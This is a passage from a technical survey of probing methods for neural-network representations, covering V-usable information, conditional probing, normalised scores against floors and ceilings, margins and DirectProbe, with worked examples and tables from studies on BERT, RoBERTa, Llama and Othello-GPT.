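Xu and colleagues describe such an increase as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) objects that processing only makes existing information more usable and creates none. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information and still holds. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) develop the same idea for observers with limited computing time. They separate the part of the data that such an observer cannot predict from the structure it can learn. Their simplest estimate of that structure is the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss, much like the excess description length in the previous section.

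Usable information assumes that the researcher has found the best member of *V*, so it does not depend on the amount of training data. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, define a version for a learner that has seen only *n* labels. This version can be negative, because a learner with few examples may predict worse with the representation than without it. As *n* grows, it converges to V-information. In their experiments, BERT's high-dimensional vectors gave less information than a simple table of word categories when labels were very scarce. The crossing loss-data curves in the previous section would produce this kind of change in ranking.

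### Information about a single example

In practice, researchers estimate V-information by training one model with the input and one without it, then comparing their log-losses on held-out examples. The same two models give a value for each example. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, call it pointwise V-information:

PVI(*r* → *y*) = −log₂ *g*[∅](*y*) + log₂ *g*′[*r*](*y*),

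where *g* is the best predictor without the input and *g*′ is the best predictor with it. The average over the data is the V-information. With two equally common classes, the first term is 1 bit. An example therefore has a PVI of 0.99 bits if the probe gives its correct label a probability of 0.99, 0.26 bits at 0.6 and −5.6 bits at 0.01. In this case a negative value means that the probe classified the example wrongly.

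Ethayarajh and colleagues used PVI to find difficult examples in text datasets. Some of the lowest-scoring sentences in CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, were mislabelled. PVI values from different models had correlations above 0.8 on SNLI, the corpus of sentence pairs, but between 0.40 and 0.65 on CoLA, where the difficulty of an example depended more on the model.

They also found that estimates of V-information can change while accuracy hardly does. They trained four language models on SNLI for ten passes through the data. By the last pass, the estimate for every model was at its lowest, although test accuracy was only slightly below its peak. Overfitting therefore shows up early in log-loss. The lower estimates don't mean that the input had become less informative to the family, because V-information is defined by the best member of *V*, and an overfitted model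 is not the best member. Likewise, a difference in estimated V-information between two layers may come from how well each probe was trained.

### At the ceiling

Usable information cannot exceed the V-entropy of the label, so it saturates too. For two equally common classes, the maximum is 1 bit. In the Gaussian example from the first section, a linear probe can represent the true label probabilities exactly, so the linearly usable information equals the mutual information. (The overlap between the classes in that example is truly random, whereas in a real layer other features of the input may cause it.)

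| | Layer A | Layer B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between class means | 6 | 8 | |
| Usable information (bits) | 0.9944 | 0.9999 | 1.006 |
| Remaining log-loss (bits) | 0.0056 | 0.00013 | 41 |
| Error rate | 0.00135 | 0.000032 | 43 |

The difference in usable information is only 0.0055 bits, but layer A's remaining loss is 41 times layer B's. One can also express the difference as a share of the largest possible improvement, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) does for product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. After ChatGPT's release, the information in the listings that a language model could use to predict an AI agent's choices rose by 0.143 bits, more than 40% of the maximum possible increase. On the same scale, layer B closes 98% of the gap between layer A and the maximum.

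However, the ratio of error rates is just as large, so most of the apparent gain comes from comparing errors instead of scores, as with codelength on ELMo. Log-loss has little advantage over error rate here because it depends mainly on the same few misclassified examples. In layer A, the 0.13% of examples on the wrong side of the boundary contribute about 70% of the log-loss. A test set of 500 items contains none of these examples half the time, and the measured log-loss is then much too low.

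Log-loss therefore needs nearly as large a test set as accuracy does. The expected difference between layers A and B reaches two standard errors with about 2,400 test items, compared with 3,200 for accuracy. For distances of 8 and 10, the figures are about 100,000 and 130,000. Estimating the ratio of the two losses takes far more data than showing that one is larger. Estimating the ratio of 41 with a standard error of about a quarter of its value would take around 400,000 test items, because layer B produces only three errors in every 100,000.

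These figures also assume perfect labels and the best possible linear probe. If a random 1% of the labels are wrong, the lowest achievable losses are 0.085 bits for layer A and 0.081 for layer B, and the ratio falls from 41 to about 1.06. If the probe makes a single confident mistake with a loss of 20 bits, the average loss over 500 items rises by 0.04 bits, about seven times layer A's true loss. The ratio is informative only if the test set contains a reasonable number of errors on the better layer, wrong labels are much rarer than those errors, and the loss added by an imperfect probe is small compared with the true losses.

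Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of estimates from finite data, but it is too loose to help when probe accuracy is at its ceiling. The bound requires a minimum on the probabilities the predictors can give. If that minimum is one in a million and there are 500 examples, one of the bound's two terms alone allows an error of almost 5 bits at 95% confidence, although the quantity being estimated lies between 0 and 1. Reducing that term to the size of the difference between layers A and B would take about 400 million examples. The bound covers the worst case, so actual errors are usually far smaller.

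### Smaller families of probes

Removing members from *V* can raise the conditional V-entropy but never lower it. If the remaining members can match the label frequencies, usable information falls or stays the same. A researcher can shrink *V* in this way to bring the usable information in two saturated layers below the maximum.

Suppose *V* contains only linear probes whose weight vector has length at most 1. A probe in this family cannot reach the high confidence that layers A and B justify, so its log-loss depends on how far typical points lie from the boundary. The difference in usable information grows from 0.0055 to 0.066 bits, and a few dozen test items are enough to detect it.

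The disadvantage is that the restriction may favour a layer for reasons unrelated to how well it separates the classes. The table shows this for two restrictions. It assumes that layer A separates the classes along a single coordinate, while layer B spreads the difference evenly over 100 coordinates, with class means 0.8 standard deviations apart in each. (Together these give the distance of 8.)

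| Family of linear probes | Layer A (bits) | Layer B (bits) | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.9944 | 0.9999 | B |
| Weight length at most 1 | 0.892 | 0.958 | B |
| Weight length at most 1, activations of A doubled | 0.977 | 0.958 | A |
| One coordinate only | 0.9944 | 0.11 | A |

Doubling the activations in layer A does not change how much its classes overlap, but it moves A ahead of B when the probe's weights are limited in size. A also ranks first when each probe can use only one coordinate, because no single coordinate of B predicts the label well. That ranking is correct for judging whether a single unit encodes the property, but wrong for judging how well the whole layer does.

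Researchers should therefore choose the family based on their question and fix it before they compare layers. No choice of family is neutral, even with standardised activations. The choice matters less if several reasonable families rank the layers in the same order.

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, ran such a check on image-recognition networks with trained and with random weights. For each layer, they trained decoders of different sizes to reconstruct the layer's input from its output. They scored each decoder by the share of variance it recovered, which corresponds to a form of usable information. When the layer compressed its input, larger decoders recovered more, so the scores depended on the decoder family. But in 18 of 20 combinations of layer and network, the linear decoder and the largest one gave the same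 result for whether trained or random weights preserved more of the input. The measure also saturated for layers that only expanded the number of channels and so had nothing to compress, with scores close to 1 at every depth of ResNet50.

### Language-model layers and comparisons between representations

The logit lens uses a language model's own output matrix as a predictor for any layer. It applies the matrix to an intermediate layer's activations, as if that layer were the last, to get a probability for each word in the vocabulary. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used it to measure how much usable information each layer contains about an answer given in the prompt. In the Llama models, the measured amount was generally higher in some intermediate layers than in the last one.

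Yuan and colleagues then tried to preserve the answer by amplifying one layer's activations. On questions whose context can contradict what the model learned in training, multiplying the activations by five raised Llama2-7B's score from 54.3 to 75.0. Reading the answer directly from the best intermediate layer gave 70.8, which supports the finding that the answer is easier to read before the final layer. However, they chose the layer by its performance on a validation set, so the experiments do not test whether V-information would have identified the right layer.

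*From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the logit lens with a trained linear probe on the same layers. Both predicted the next token, and each was scored by how much it reduced log-loss relative to token frequencies alone. The trained probe's score was positive in the early layers, rose with depth and then levelled off. The logit lens's score began below zero and continued to rise towards the trained probe's, so it still distinguished between layers after the trained probe's score had stopped doing so.

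Further training with reinforcement learning widened the contrast between the two scores. It lowered the logit-lens score by as much as 0.83 nats in the later layers, while the linear-probe score changed by no more than 0.10 nats in either direction, so a researcher using only the linear probe would have missed most of the effect.

The logit-lens score is not strictly V-information, because Xu and colleagues require that the predictor be able to ignore its input, and a single fixed predictor cannot. This is why the score can fall below zero. A low score may also mean only that an early layer stores information in a format that does not match the output matrix. Dai and colleagues therefore focus on how the scores change with training.

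Usable information also gives a way to compare two representations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines two representations as functionally similar for a task if neither adds usable information about the label to the other. Conditional probing, which Garg relates to baselines for probe scores, is also based on this conditional quantity. Almudévar and Ortega show that the quantity is directly linked to model stitching, in which a researcher trains a small connecting layer so that one network's activations can feed another network's classifier. The extra log-loss that remains with the best connecting layer is the usable information that the first representation lacks. Here too, the result depends on the family of maps allowed. Two representations that differ when the connecting layer must be a rotation may match when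 it can be any linear map.

To get a practical score between 0 and 1, however, Almudévar and Ortega replace the difference in log-loss with the accuracy after stitching divided by the classifier's original accuracy. They calculate this ratio in both directions and take the lower value. When accuracy is at its ceiling, this score again hides differences between representations. For layers A and B, the best possible connection would give a similarity of 0.9987, even though the remaining losses differ by a factor of 41.

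In robotics, researchers can directly measure the effects of the choice of layer. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Layer Mystery of VLA*, studied robot controllers that read their input from one layer of a vision-language model. The best layer for one model was the 31st of 36. For another model, it was the 3rd on one set of tasks and the 16th on a second set.

Liu and colleagues used a score called InfoNCE to find good layers without training a controller on each. A small network receives an expert's action and *N* inputs, and must pick the input the action belongs to. Subtracting its log-loss from log *N* gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the layer and the action. The bound cannot exceed log *N*, so it saturates once the network always picks correctly.

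A perfect estimate of mutual information could never be higher for a later layer than for an earlier one. InfoNCE could be higher for a later layer because the small network can use only some of the information, which makes the score closer to usable information. Liu and colleagues give a different explanation, based on the trade-off between keeping relevant information and discarding the rest. Across six combinations of model and task set, the layer with the highest InfoNCE score had a success rate that averaged 3.7 percentage points below that of the best layer, compared with 17.9 points below for the deepest layer. Using a layer at a fixed depth did slightly better, at 3.3 to 3.5 points below, but Liu and colleagues had tuned these fixed-depth rules on the results of all six combinations.

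## Scores measured against a baseline and the available headroom

Usable information measures how much a representation improves predictions over guessing from the label frequencies. But simple inputs, such as a word's identity, often predict the label well alone, and a probe on any layer that preserves them will also score well. Conditional probing treats these inputs as a baseline and measures what the representation adds to them. A later method also divides the gain over the baseline by the largest gain possible.

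### Conditional probing

Researchers usually compare a representation with a baseline by training a probe on each and subtracting the baseline's score. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can mislead. Suppose a representation encodes part of speech only for words whose part of speech is ambiguous. Few words are ambiguous, so a probe on this representation scores lower than a probe on word identity. The difference is negative, even though the representation provides exactly the part-of-speech information that word identity lacks.

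Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes. The first probe sees the baseline *B* joined to a vector of zeros, and the second sees *B* joined to the representation *R*. The result is the first probe's log-loss minus the second's, which estimates a conditional form of V-information:

*I*ᵥ(*R* → *Y* | *B*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*, *R*).

When both probes are the best in their family, this gain cannot be negative, because the second probe can give *R* zero weight. Control functions compare separate probes, so the gain they measure can be negative.

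Hewitt and colleagues applied linear probes to RoBERTa and used its input layer (layer 0) as the baseline. The table gives their part-of-speech results, with the gains calculated from the log-losses.

| | Layer 4 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, layer alone | 97.6% | 96.9% |
| Log-loss, layer alone (bits) | 0.117 | 0.161 |
| Gain over layer 0, separate probes (bits) | 0.219 | 0.175 |
| Accuracy, joined to layer 0 | 97.7% | 97.5% |
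| Log-loss, joined to layer 0 (bits) | 0.109 | 0.116 |
| Conditional gain (bits) | 0.226 | 0.219 |

With separate probes, the gain falls by 20% between layers 4 and 12, which suggests that the deeper layers lose information about parts of speech. The conditional gain falls by only 3%, so most of what the deeper layers lose is information that layer 0 already provides, and what they add from context remains usable. Conditioning has a smaller effect for grammatical relations, where it reduces the difference between the two layers from 0.119 to 0.089 bits. It does not change the trend across layers for named entities or sentiment.

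Every probe receives the word's identity from the baseline, so how easily a probe can read that identity from each layer no longer matters. This corrects the problem that made selectivity unreliable for comparing layers.

However, conditional probing does not reveal differences that saturation hides. When RoBERTa's layers 4 to 11 are each joined to layer 0, the probes all have an accuracy of 97.7% and log-losses between 0.108 and 0.111 bits, so the layers look more alike than before. The baseline's log-loss is the same for every layer, so the ranking depends only on the joined probe's log-loss, which saturates as usable information does. The conditional gains of layers A and B from the first section can differ by at most 0.006 bits, whatever the baseline.

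### Floor, upper reference point and headroom

A conditional gain of 0.2 bits is large if the input could add at most 0.25 bits, and small if it could add 2. Garg therefore measures probe scores between two reference points. The researcher first chooses the quantity to predict, *T*, a set of simple inputs, *O*, and the full input, *I*, which includes *O*. For a numerical target, the reference points are

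floor = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *O*)] / Var(*T*),

upper reference point = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *I*)] / Var(*T*).

Var(*T* | *O*) is the variance that remains in *T* once *O* is known, so the floor is the *R*² of the best possible predictor that sees only the simple inputs. The upper reference point, which Garg calls the ceiling, is the *R*² of the best possible predictor that sees everything. The difference between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is

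*U* = (*R*² of the probe − floor) / headroom.

A network computes its representation from *I*, so no probe on that representation can score above the upper reference point. A probe can score below the lower one, which makes *U* negative. For class labels, Garg replaces *R*² with accuracy.

Garg's analysis of scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, shows why the normalisation matters. Probes reached an *R*² of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The baselines were 0.60 and 0.13, and the upper reference point was 0.97 on both, so the probes recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%.

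Headroom can vanish in two ways. Suppose *T* depends on the simple inputs and on a hidden variable *Z*, which the network has to infer from the rest of the input, *X*.

- If *T* hardly depends on *Z*, the simple inputs predict *T* almost as well as the full input does, and the floor rises towards the upper reference point. Garg proves that the headroom is at most E[*L*² Var(*Z* | *O*)] / Var(*T*), where *L* is the fastest rate at which *T* changes with *Z* for given simple inputs.
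- If *X* reveals little about *Z*, nothing can predict the part of *T* that depends on *Z*, and the upper reference point falls towards the floor. The headroom is then at most *M*² MI(*X*; *Z* | *O*) / (2 Var(*T*)), where *M* is the most that *T* can vary with *Z*, and MI is the mutual information, in nats, between *X* and *Z* given *O*.

Garg simulated single-cell data and separately varied how strongly the target depended on a hidden variable and how well the data revealed that variable. The headroom stayed large only when both were high.

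### A drop in the probe score without a worse representation

Garg's main experiment uses small transformers that perform meta-analysis, the statistical combination of several studies of the same effect. Each input lists the results of 32 simulated studies and their sampling variances, *σᵢ*². The true effect also varies between studies, with a variance *τ*² (the heterogeneity) that is not included in the input. The transformer has to estimate the average effect, and weighting the studies correctly requires inferring *τ*² from how much their results differ.

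The probe's target is the logarithm of the total precision, log Σ 1/(*σᵢ*² + *τ*²). The sampling variances *σᵢ*² are the simple inputs, and the studies' results provide the additional evidence about *τ*². Because Garg generated the data, the reference points could be computed exactly by numerical integration.

Garg then tested the transformers on noisier studies, where the median share of a study's variance due to sampling was 0.71, up from 0.31. The table gives the results for the largest transformer, which has 794,000 parameters.

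| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe *R*² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Upper reference point | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Normalised score | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Conditional gain in *R*², linear probes | 0.58 | 0.31 |

The probe recovered about the same share of the headroom as before, since the rise from 0.78 to 0.82 is within the variation between training runs. The headroom itself fell by more than half, mainly because noisier results contain less information about *τ*². Judged by the raw score or the conditional gain alone, the representation would seem to have become much worse. For *τ*² itself, the raw score fell from 0.64 to 0.34, while the normalised score stayed at about 0.85.

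The transformer's prediction error nevertheless rose twelvefold, and its ratio to the error of an estimator that knows *τ*² rose from 1.03 to 2.08. Garg did not calculate the lowest error possible without knowing *τ*², so the transformer may also have become worse at turning its representation into an estimate. The normalised score does not measure that ability.

### Four language-model claims against a simpler floor

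Garg also calculated floors for four well-known probing results on language models. Most floors come from classifiers or regressors trained on counts of short character or word sequences in the input text. For Othello, a board game in which a move can flip the opponent's discs, the floor comes from a record of which player placed each disc, ignoring any flips. Garg set the upper reference point to 1 throughout. The scores for places are *R*² values from Llama-2-70B, and the others are accuracies.

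| Property | Floor | Probe | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Location of places in the US | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello: black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello: black, white or empty (nonlinear probe) | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Othello: mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
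| Truth: trained on number comparisons, tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |
| User's socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.14 |

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) reported that Llama-2 represents the location of named places. The claim holds at the scale of the world and the US, although the spelling of a name already predicts much of the place's location. It does not hold for New York City, where Llama-2-7B scored 0.22, below the floor, and the larger model scored 0.36, within the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Borough names and street numbers may explain these scores.

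Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) probed Othello-GPT, a network trained only on sequences of moves, for the colour of the disc on each square. A linear probe for black and white was less accurate than a baseline that used only the record of who placed each disc. Adding the network's representation to that record changed accuracy by −0.001. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled discs by whether they belong to the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe recovered most of the information that the record lacks about which discs were later flipped, and adding the representation to the record raised accuracy by 0.18. The results still support the claim that the network tracks the board, but a linear probe finds the board only when discs are labelled relative to the player about to move.

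The strength of the probing evidence for Marks and Tegmark's (2023) claim that models represent truth along a linear direction depends on the dataset. On two datasets of statements such as "fifty is larger than forty", a classifier that saw only the wording reached 0.99 and 0.97, so a high probe score on them means little. Garg found that the same kind of classifier did no better than chance on statements about Spanish–English translations, where the published probes reached 0.97.

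The claim about users has the least support. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) probed Llama-2-Chat for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Language models generated the conversations by playing users with a given attribute, and the wording reveals that attribute. All four scores in the table lie within the floor's 95% confidence interval. Garg concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

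Probes have beaten such text baselines in other studies. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a probe did significantly better on the evaluation datasets than a classifier based on weighted word counts.

A text-only floor is less clear-cut than the floor in the meta-analysis experiment. The model's whole input is a place name, so the baseline's input contains the same information as the model's. The floor measures only what a simple classifier can learn from the probe's training data. The headroom above it includes any gain from facts the language model learned earlier, such as where a city is.

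### Errors in the reference points

Outside simulations, researchers have to estimate both reference points. The estimated floor is usually too low, because a better classifier or more data could raise it. This makes the normalised score too high. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 training labels and 0.904 with about 5,000.

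The floor also depends on which inputs count as simple. With only the move number and the square's position as inputs, Garg's Othello floor was 0.62, and the nonlinear probe's normalised score was 0.72 instead of 0.45. Garg recommends choosing the inputs before looking at the probe scores, or reporting several floors from progressively richer inputs.

An upper reference point that is too low also inflates the score. In the meta-analysis experiment, Garg estimated both reference points with linear predictors and got an upper one of 0.63 instead of the exact 0.82. A linear probe's score of 0.60 then became a normalised score of 0.95. That 0.95 is a reasonable estimate of the share of linearly usable information that the representation preserves, but it overstates the share of everything that can be predicted from the input. Setting the upper reference point to 1, as Garg did for the language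 models, lowers any positive score.

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they score models by how well they predict brain activity. No model can predict the recordings perfectly because they are noisy. Researchers therefore divide a model's score by an estimate of the best possible score, called the noise ceiling. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) found that the common estimators underestimate this ceiling, each in different settings. One of them estimates noise from the variation between repeated recordings. If the recordings come from different people, it counts differences between their responses as noise, which makes the estimated ceiling too low and the models' scores too high.

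Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) report enough scores in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* to show how much these choices matter. They probed language models for how strongly a reader emphasised each word of an audiobook, on a three-level scale. A linear probe on the best layer of Qwen3.8 27B reached 66.7%. The table applies Garg's formula with different reference points taken from their results.

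| Floor | Upper reference point | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| 62.9% (linear probe on the input layer) | 68.8% (best text model) | 0.64 |
| 66.6% (recurrent network on random word vectors) | 68.8% (best text model) | 0.05 |
| 62.9% (linear probe on the input layer) | 91.4% (labels recomputed from the recordings) | 0.13 |

The second baseline is unfair to the linear probe, because the recurrent network can learn from neighbouring words by itself. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore judge the representation by comparing the same linear probe's scores on both layers. The two upper reference points measure different things, because the recording reveals choices the reader made that the text does not determine.

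### When the floor is close to 1

Suppose a text-only baseline has an accuracy of 0.97, a probe reaches 0.99 and the upper reference point is 1.00. The headroom is 0.03, and the probe's normalised score is 0.02/0.03 = 0.67. The text alone accounts for all but two percentage points of the probe's accuracy. The next table shows how small changes affect the normalised score in this case and when the baseline is 0.50.

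| Change | Floor near 0.97 | Floor near 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Probe accuracy 0.01 lower | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Floor 0.01 higher | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Floor 0.01 lower | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Upper reference point 0.995 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

With the high floor, a drop of one percentage point in the probe's accuracy halves the normalised score, and sampling error alone can cause such a drop. On 500 test items, the text-only classifier makes 15 errors and the probe makes 5. If their errors are independent, the normalised score has a standard error of about 0.17, so two standard errors either side span about 0.3 to 1. In Garg's re-analysis of the user attributes, the floors were between 0.92 and 0.98. A second set of published probes had accuracies between 0.91 and 0.96, but their normalised scores ranged from −0.09 to −1.17. Garg therefore compares the raw scores with the floor in this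 case.

When the upper reference point is 1, the normalised score equals 1 minus the ratio of the probe's error rate to the floor classifier's error rate, so it adds no information about the representation beyond the number of errors. If two layers share the same reference points, normalising multiplies the difference between their accuracies and the sampling error of that difference by the same factor. With a floor of 0.97, layers A and B from the first section score 0.955 and 0.999, but telling them apart still takes about 3,200 test items. The normalised score helps to compare properties, datasets or conditions whose reference points differ, but not layers that are all at the ceiling on the same data.

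A more promising approach is to change the test in a way that lowers the baseline, as happened when Garg moved from number comparisons to translations. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did this by comparing occurrences of the same word. They took 948 words that readers emphasised only some of the time, calculated the AUROC for each word, and averaged the results. Word identity cannot help on this test, and a probe on the input layer scored 0.52, close to chance. The probe on the best layer scored 0.69, well above that baseline, which leaves ample room for layers to differ.

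## Margins and tolerance to noise

Comparing occurrences of the same word made the test harder, which kept the audiobook probes' accuracy below its ceiling. Researchers can also keep an easy test and measure margins, the distances of examples from the probe's boundary. Margins do not saturate, as in the earlier example where the average distance was 3 in layer A and 4 in layer B. But they also change with the length of the probe's weight vector, the number of training examples and the scale of the activations, so a larger margin does not always mean that the representation separates the classes better.

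### Three kinds of margin

Let the label *y* be +1 or −1. Multiplying a linear probe's score, *w·h* + *b*, by *y* makes it positive whenever the probe is right. Researchers use the word "margin" for three quantities based on this product:

- The raw score is *y*(*w·h* + *b*).
- The geometric margin is *y*(*w·h* + *b*)/‖*w*‖, where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the weight vector. It is the distance from *h* to the boundary, in the units of the activations.
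- The scaled margin is the geometric margin divided by the size of the activations, such as their root mean square (RMS) or their spread within each class.

In a probe trained on log-loss, the raw score is the logarithm of the odds that the probe gives to the correct label. The best possible probes have an average raw score of 18 in layer A and 32 in layer B, which is half the squared distance between the class means in each layer. The table shows how three changes affect each kind of margin.

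| Change | Raw score | Geometric margin | Scaled margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and bias double | doubles | same | same |
| Activations double and the weights halve | same | doubles | same |
| Class means move from 6 to 8 apart | 18 to 32 | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 |

Only the change in the last row affects how much the classes overlap, and the scaled margin is the only measure that responds to that change and no other. Comparing a raw score from one study with a geometric margin from another is meaningless. Even within one study, dividing all scores by a constant, as temperature scaling does, changes the raw score without changing any prediction.

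With the best boundary in each layer, the expected difference in average margin between A and B reaches two standard errors with eight test items per layer, compared with about 3,200 for accuracy. If a random 1% of the labels are wrong, the average margin falls by only 2%, from 3 to 2.94 in layer A. The smallest margin in a dataset is much less stable, because one mislabelled example can make it negative.

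The right measure of activation size is less obvious. RMS includes every coordinate, even those unrelated to the property. Suppose layer A has 4,096 coordinates and one irrelevant coordinate is always 200. This raises the RMS from about 1 to 3.3 and lowers the RMS-scaled margin from 3 to 0.9, although the classes overlap as much as before. Subtracting the mean activation fixes this case, but it doesn't help when the irrelevant coordinate varies widely between examples. Dividing by the spread within each class along the probe's direction avoids both problems.

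### Why the weights keep growing

A linear probe that classifies every training example correctly can always lower its log-loss by scaling up its weights. Each example adds ln(1 + e^(−*s*)) to the loss, where *s* is its raw score, so the loss approaches zero as the weights grow, without reaching it. Logistic regression therefore has no finite solution on such data.

Under plain gradient descent, the length *c* of the weights grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps *t*. Let *γ* be the distance from the boundary to the closest training examples. Once *c* is large, these examples dominate the loss, so both the loss and its gradient are roughly proportional to e^(−*cγ*). The steps get smaller as *c* grows but never stop, and solving for *c* after *t* steps gives *cγ* ≈ ln *t* plus a constant. The product *cγ* is the raw score of the closest examples, so training ten times longer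 adds about 2.3 (ln 10) to that score in any representation.

The raw score therefore depends much more on when training stopped than on the size of the gap between the classes. If we double every activation, *γ* doubles, but the weight vector ends up only about half as long, so the raw scores barely change.

As the weight vector grows longer, it turns towards the direction that maximises the smallest geometric margin. Suppose the weights have length 20 and two examples have geometric margins of 1 and 1.5. Their losses are about e^(−20) and e^(−30), so the closer example contributes about 22,000 times as much to the total loss. For weights of a given length, the boundary with the lowest loss is therefore the one that keeps the closest examples as far away as possible. This is the maximum-margin boundary, which a support vector machine (SVM) finds directly. Gradient descent turns towards it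 slowly, because the gradient is already tiny by the time the closest examples dominate the loss.

Weight decay makes the solution finite, but the length of the weight vector then depends on the strength of the penalty. Reblitz-Richardson used no weight decay and stopped after 50 passes through the data, so the number of passes limited the vector's length. In either case, the researcher's settings partly determine the raw score. Dividing by ‖*w*‖ removes the effect of length but not of direction, so a probe stopped early may still have a different boundary from one trained for longer.

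### Random labels also have a training margin

A linear probe can fit random labels when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Every training example then has a positive margin, which can be large. Suppose *n* random points in *d* dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension. The shortest weight vector that gives every point a raw score of exactly 1 has a squared length of about *n*/(*d* − *n*), so each point lies about √((*d* − *n*)/*n*) from the boundary. For 500 points in 4,096 dimensions, that distance is 2.7.

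The table extends this calculation to layers A and B, with the same number of examples and dimensions. Each probe puts all its training examples at the same distance from the boundary.

| Labels | Training margin | Average margin on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7 | 0 |
| Real, layer A | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Real, layer B | 4.6 | 3.0 |

Fitting noise alone produces a training margin of 2.7 for random labels, compared with 3.9 for layer A. On new examples, the average margin for random labels falls to zero. Researchers should therefore measure margins on held-out examples, or at least compare training margins with those for shuffled labels.

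Held-out margins still depend on the amount of training data. The averages of 2.0 and 3.0 are below the 3 and 4 that the best boundaries would give, because 500 examples are too few to determine the right direction precisely in 4,096 dimensions. The probes should therefore have the same number of training examples in every layer, as with codelength.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, measured a similar bias in an estimate of class separation. They generated 300 artificial examples in 768 dimensions with no difference between the classes. The usual estimate, which uses the same examples throughout, put the class means 3.24 standard deviations apart. Real classes that far apart would give an AUROC of 0.99. An estimate that multiplies the class differences measured in two separate halves of the data gave 0.50, because errors in the two halves are independent and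 tend to cancel.

### DirectProbe

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DirectProbe*, measure distances between groups of labelled examples instead of training a probe to predict the labels, because probes can be unreliable. On one task, predicting the meaning of prepositions, the accuracy of the same classifier varied by as much as 8 points between training runs. They wanted to describe all the boundaries that fit the training data, rather than the one that a single training run finds.

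Their algorithm builds clusters from the bottom up:

1. Each training example starts as its own cluster.
2. The algorithm finds the two closest clusters with the same label, measured between their centres, and tries to merge them.
3. It keeps the merged cluster only if its convex hull (the smallest convex region containing its points) does not overlap the hull of any cluster with another label. A linear program checks this by looking for a flat boundary between the two.
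4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no more clusters can merge.

If the algorithm ends with one cluster per label, a linear classifier can fit the training set perfectly. On part-of-speech tagging with 17 tags, four of the five models ended with 17 clusters, while RoBERTa-large ended with 1,487. A linear SVM confirmed the difference, with a training accuracy of 100% on those four models and 99.97% on RoBERTa-large. A few points can therefore greatly change the number of clusters.

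The distance between two clusters is the shortest distance between their hulls. Zhou and Srikumar compute it by training a linear SVM to separate the two clusters in the training data and doubling its margin. For each representation, they report the smallest distance between any two clusters with different labels. The table gives this distance for BERT's last layer and the test accuracy of the best of many classifiers, both before and after fine-tuning on each task.

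| Task | Distance before | Distance after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition role | 0.778 | 4.231 | 77.51 | 81.62 |
| Preposition function | 0.333 | 2.686 | 86.13 | 88.40 |
| Parts of speech | 0.301 | 0.770 | 93.59 | 95.95 |
| Semantic relations | 0.421 | 4.734 | 86.85 | 90.03 |
| Dependency relations | 0.345 | 1.075 | 91.52 | 94.82 |

Fine-tuning increased the distance between clusters by a factor of 2.6 to 11 and raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points. However, the distances are in the units of the activations, so part of the increase could come from larger activations after fine-tuning. The distances also cannot be compared between tasks. After fine-tuning, preposition roles had the lowest accuracy of the five tasks but the second-largest distance, and parts of speech had the highest accuracy but the smallest distance. Dataset size may contribute, because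 adding an example to a cluster can enlarge its hull, which can reduce the distance but never increase it.

Across BERT's 12 layers, the smallest distance and the best accuracy both rose and then fell. This agreement supports DirectProbe, but accuracy alone could show the same pattern.

Distances also helped predict which labels a classifier confuses. Zhou and Srikumar divided the pairs of labels into small, medium and large distances and counted the errors in each group. For preposition functions, 97% of the errors involved pairs at a small distance, but only 42% of the pairs were in that group. For dependency relations, over 99% of the errors did, but the group contained 86% of all pairs, so this result is weaker evidence. Common labels could explain some of this pattern, because having more examples brings their hulls closer to those of other labels and also creates more chances for errors.

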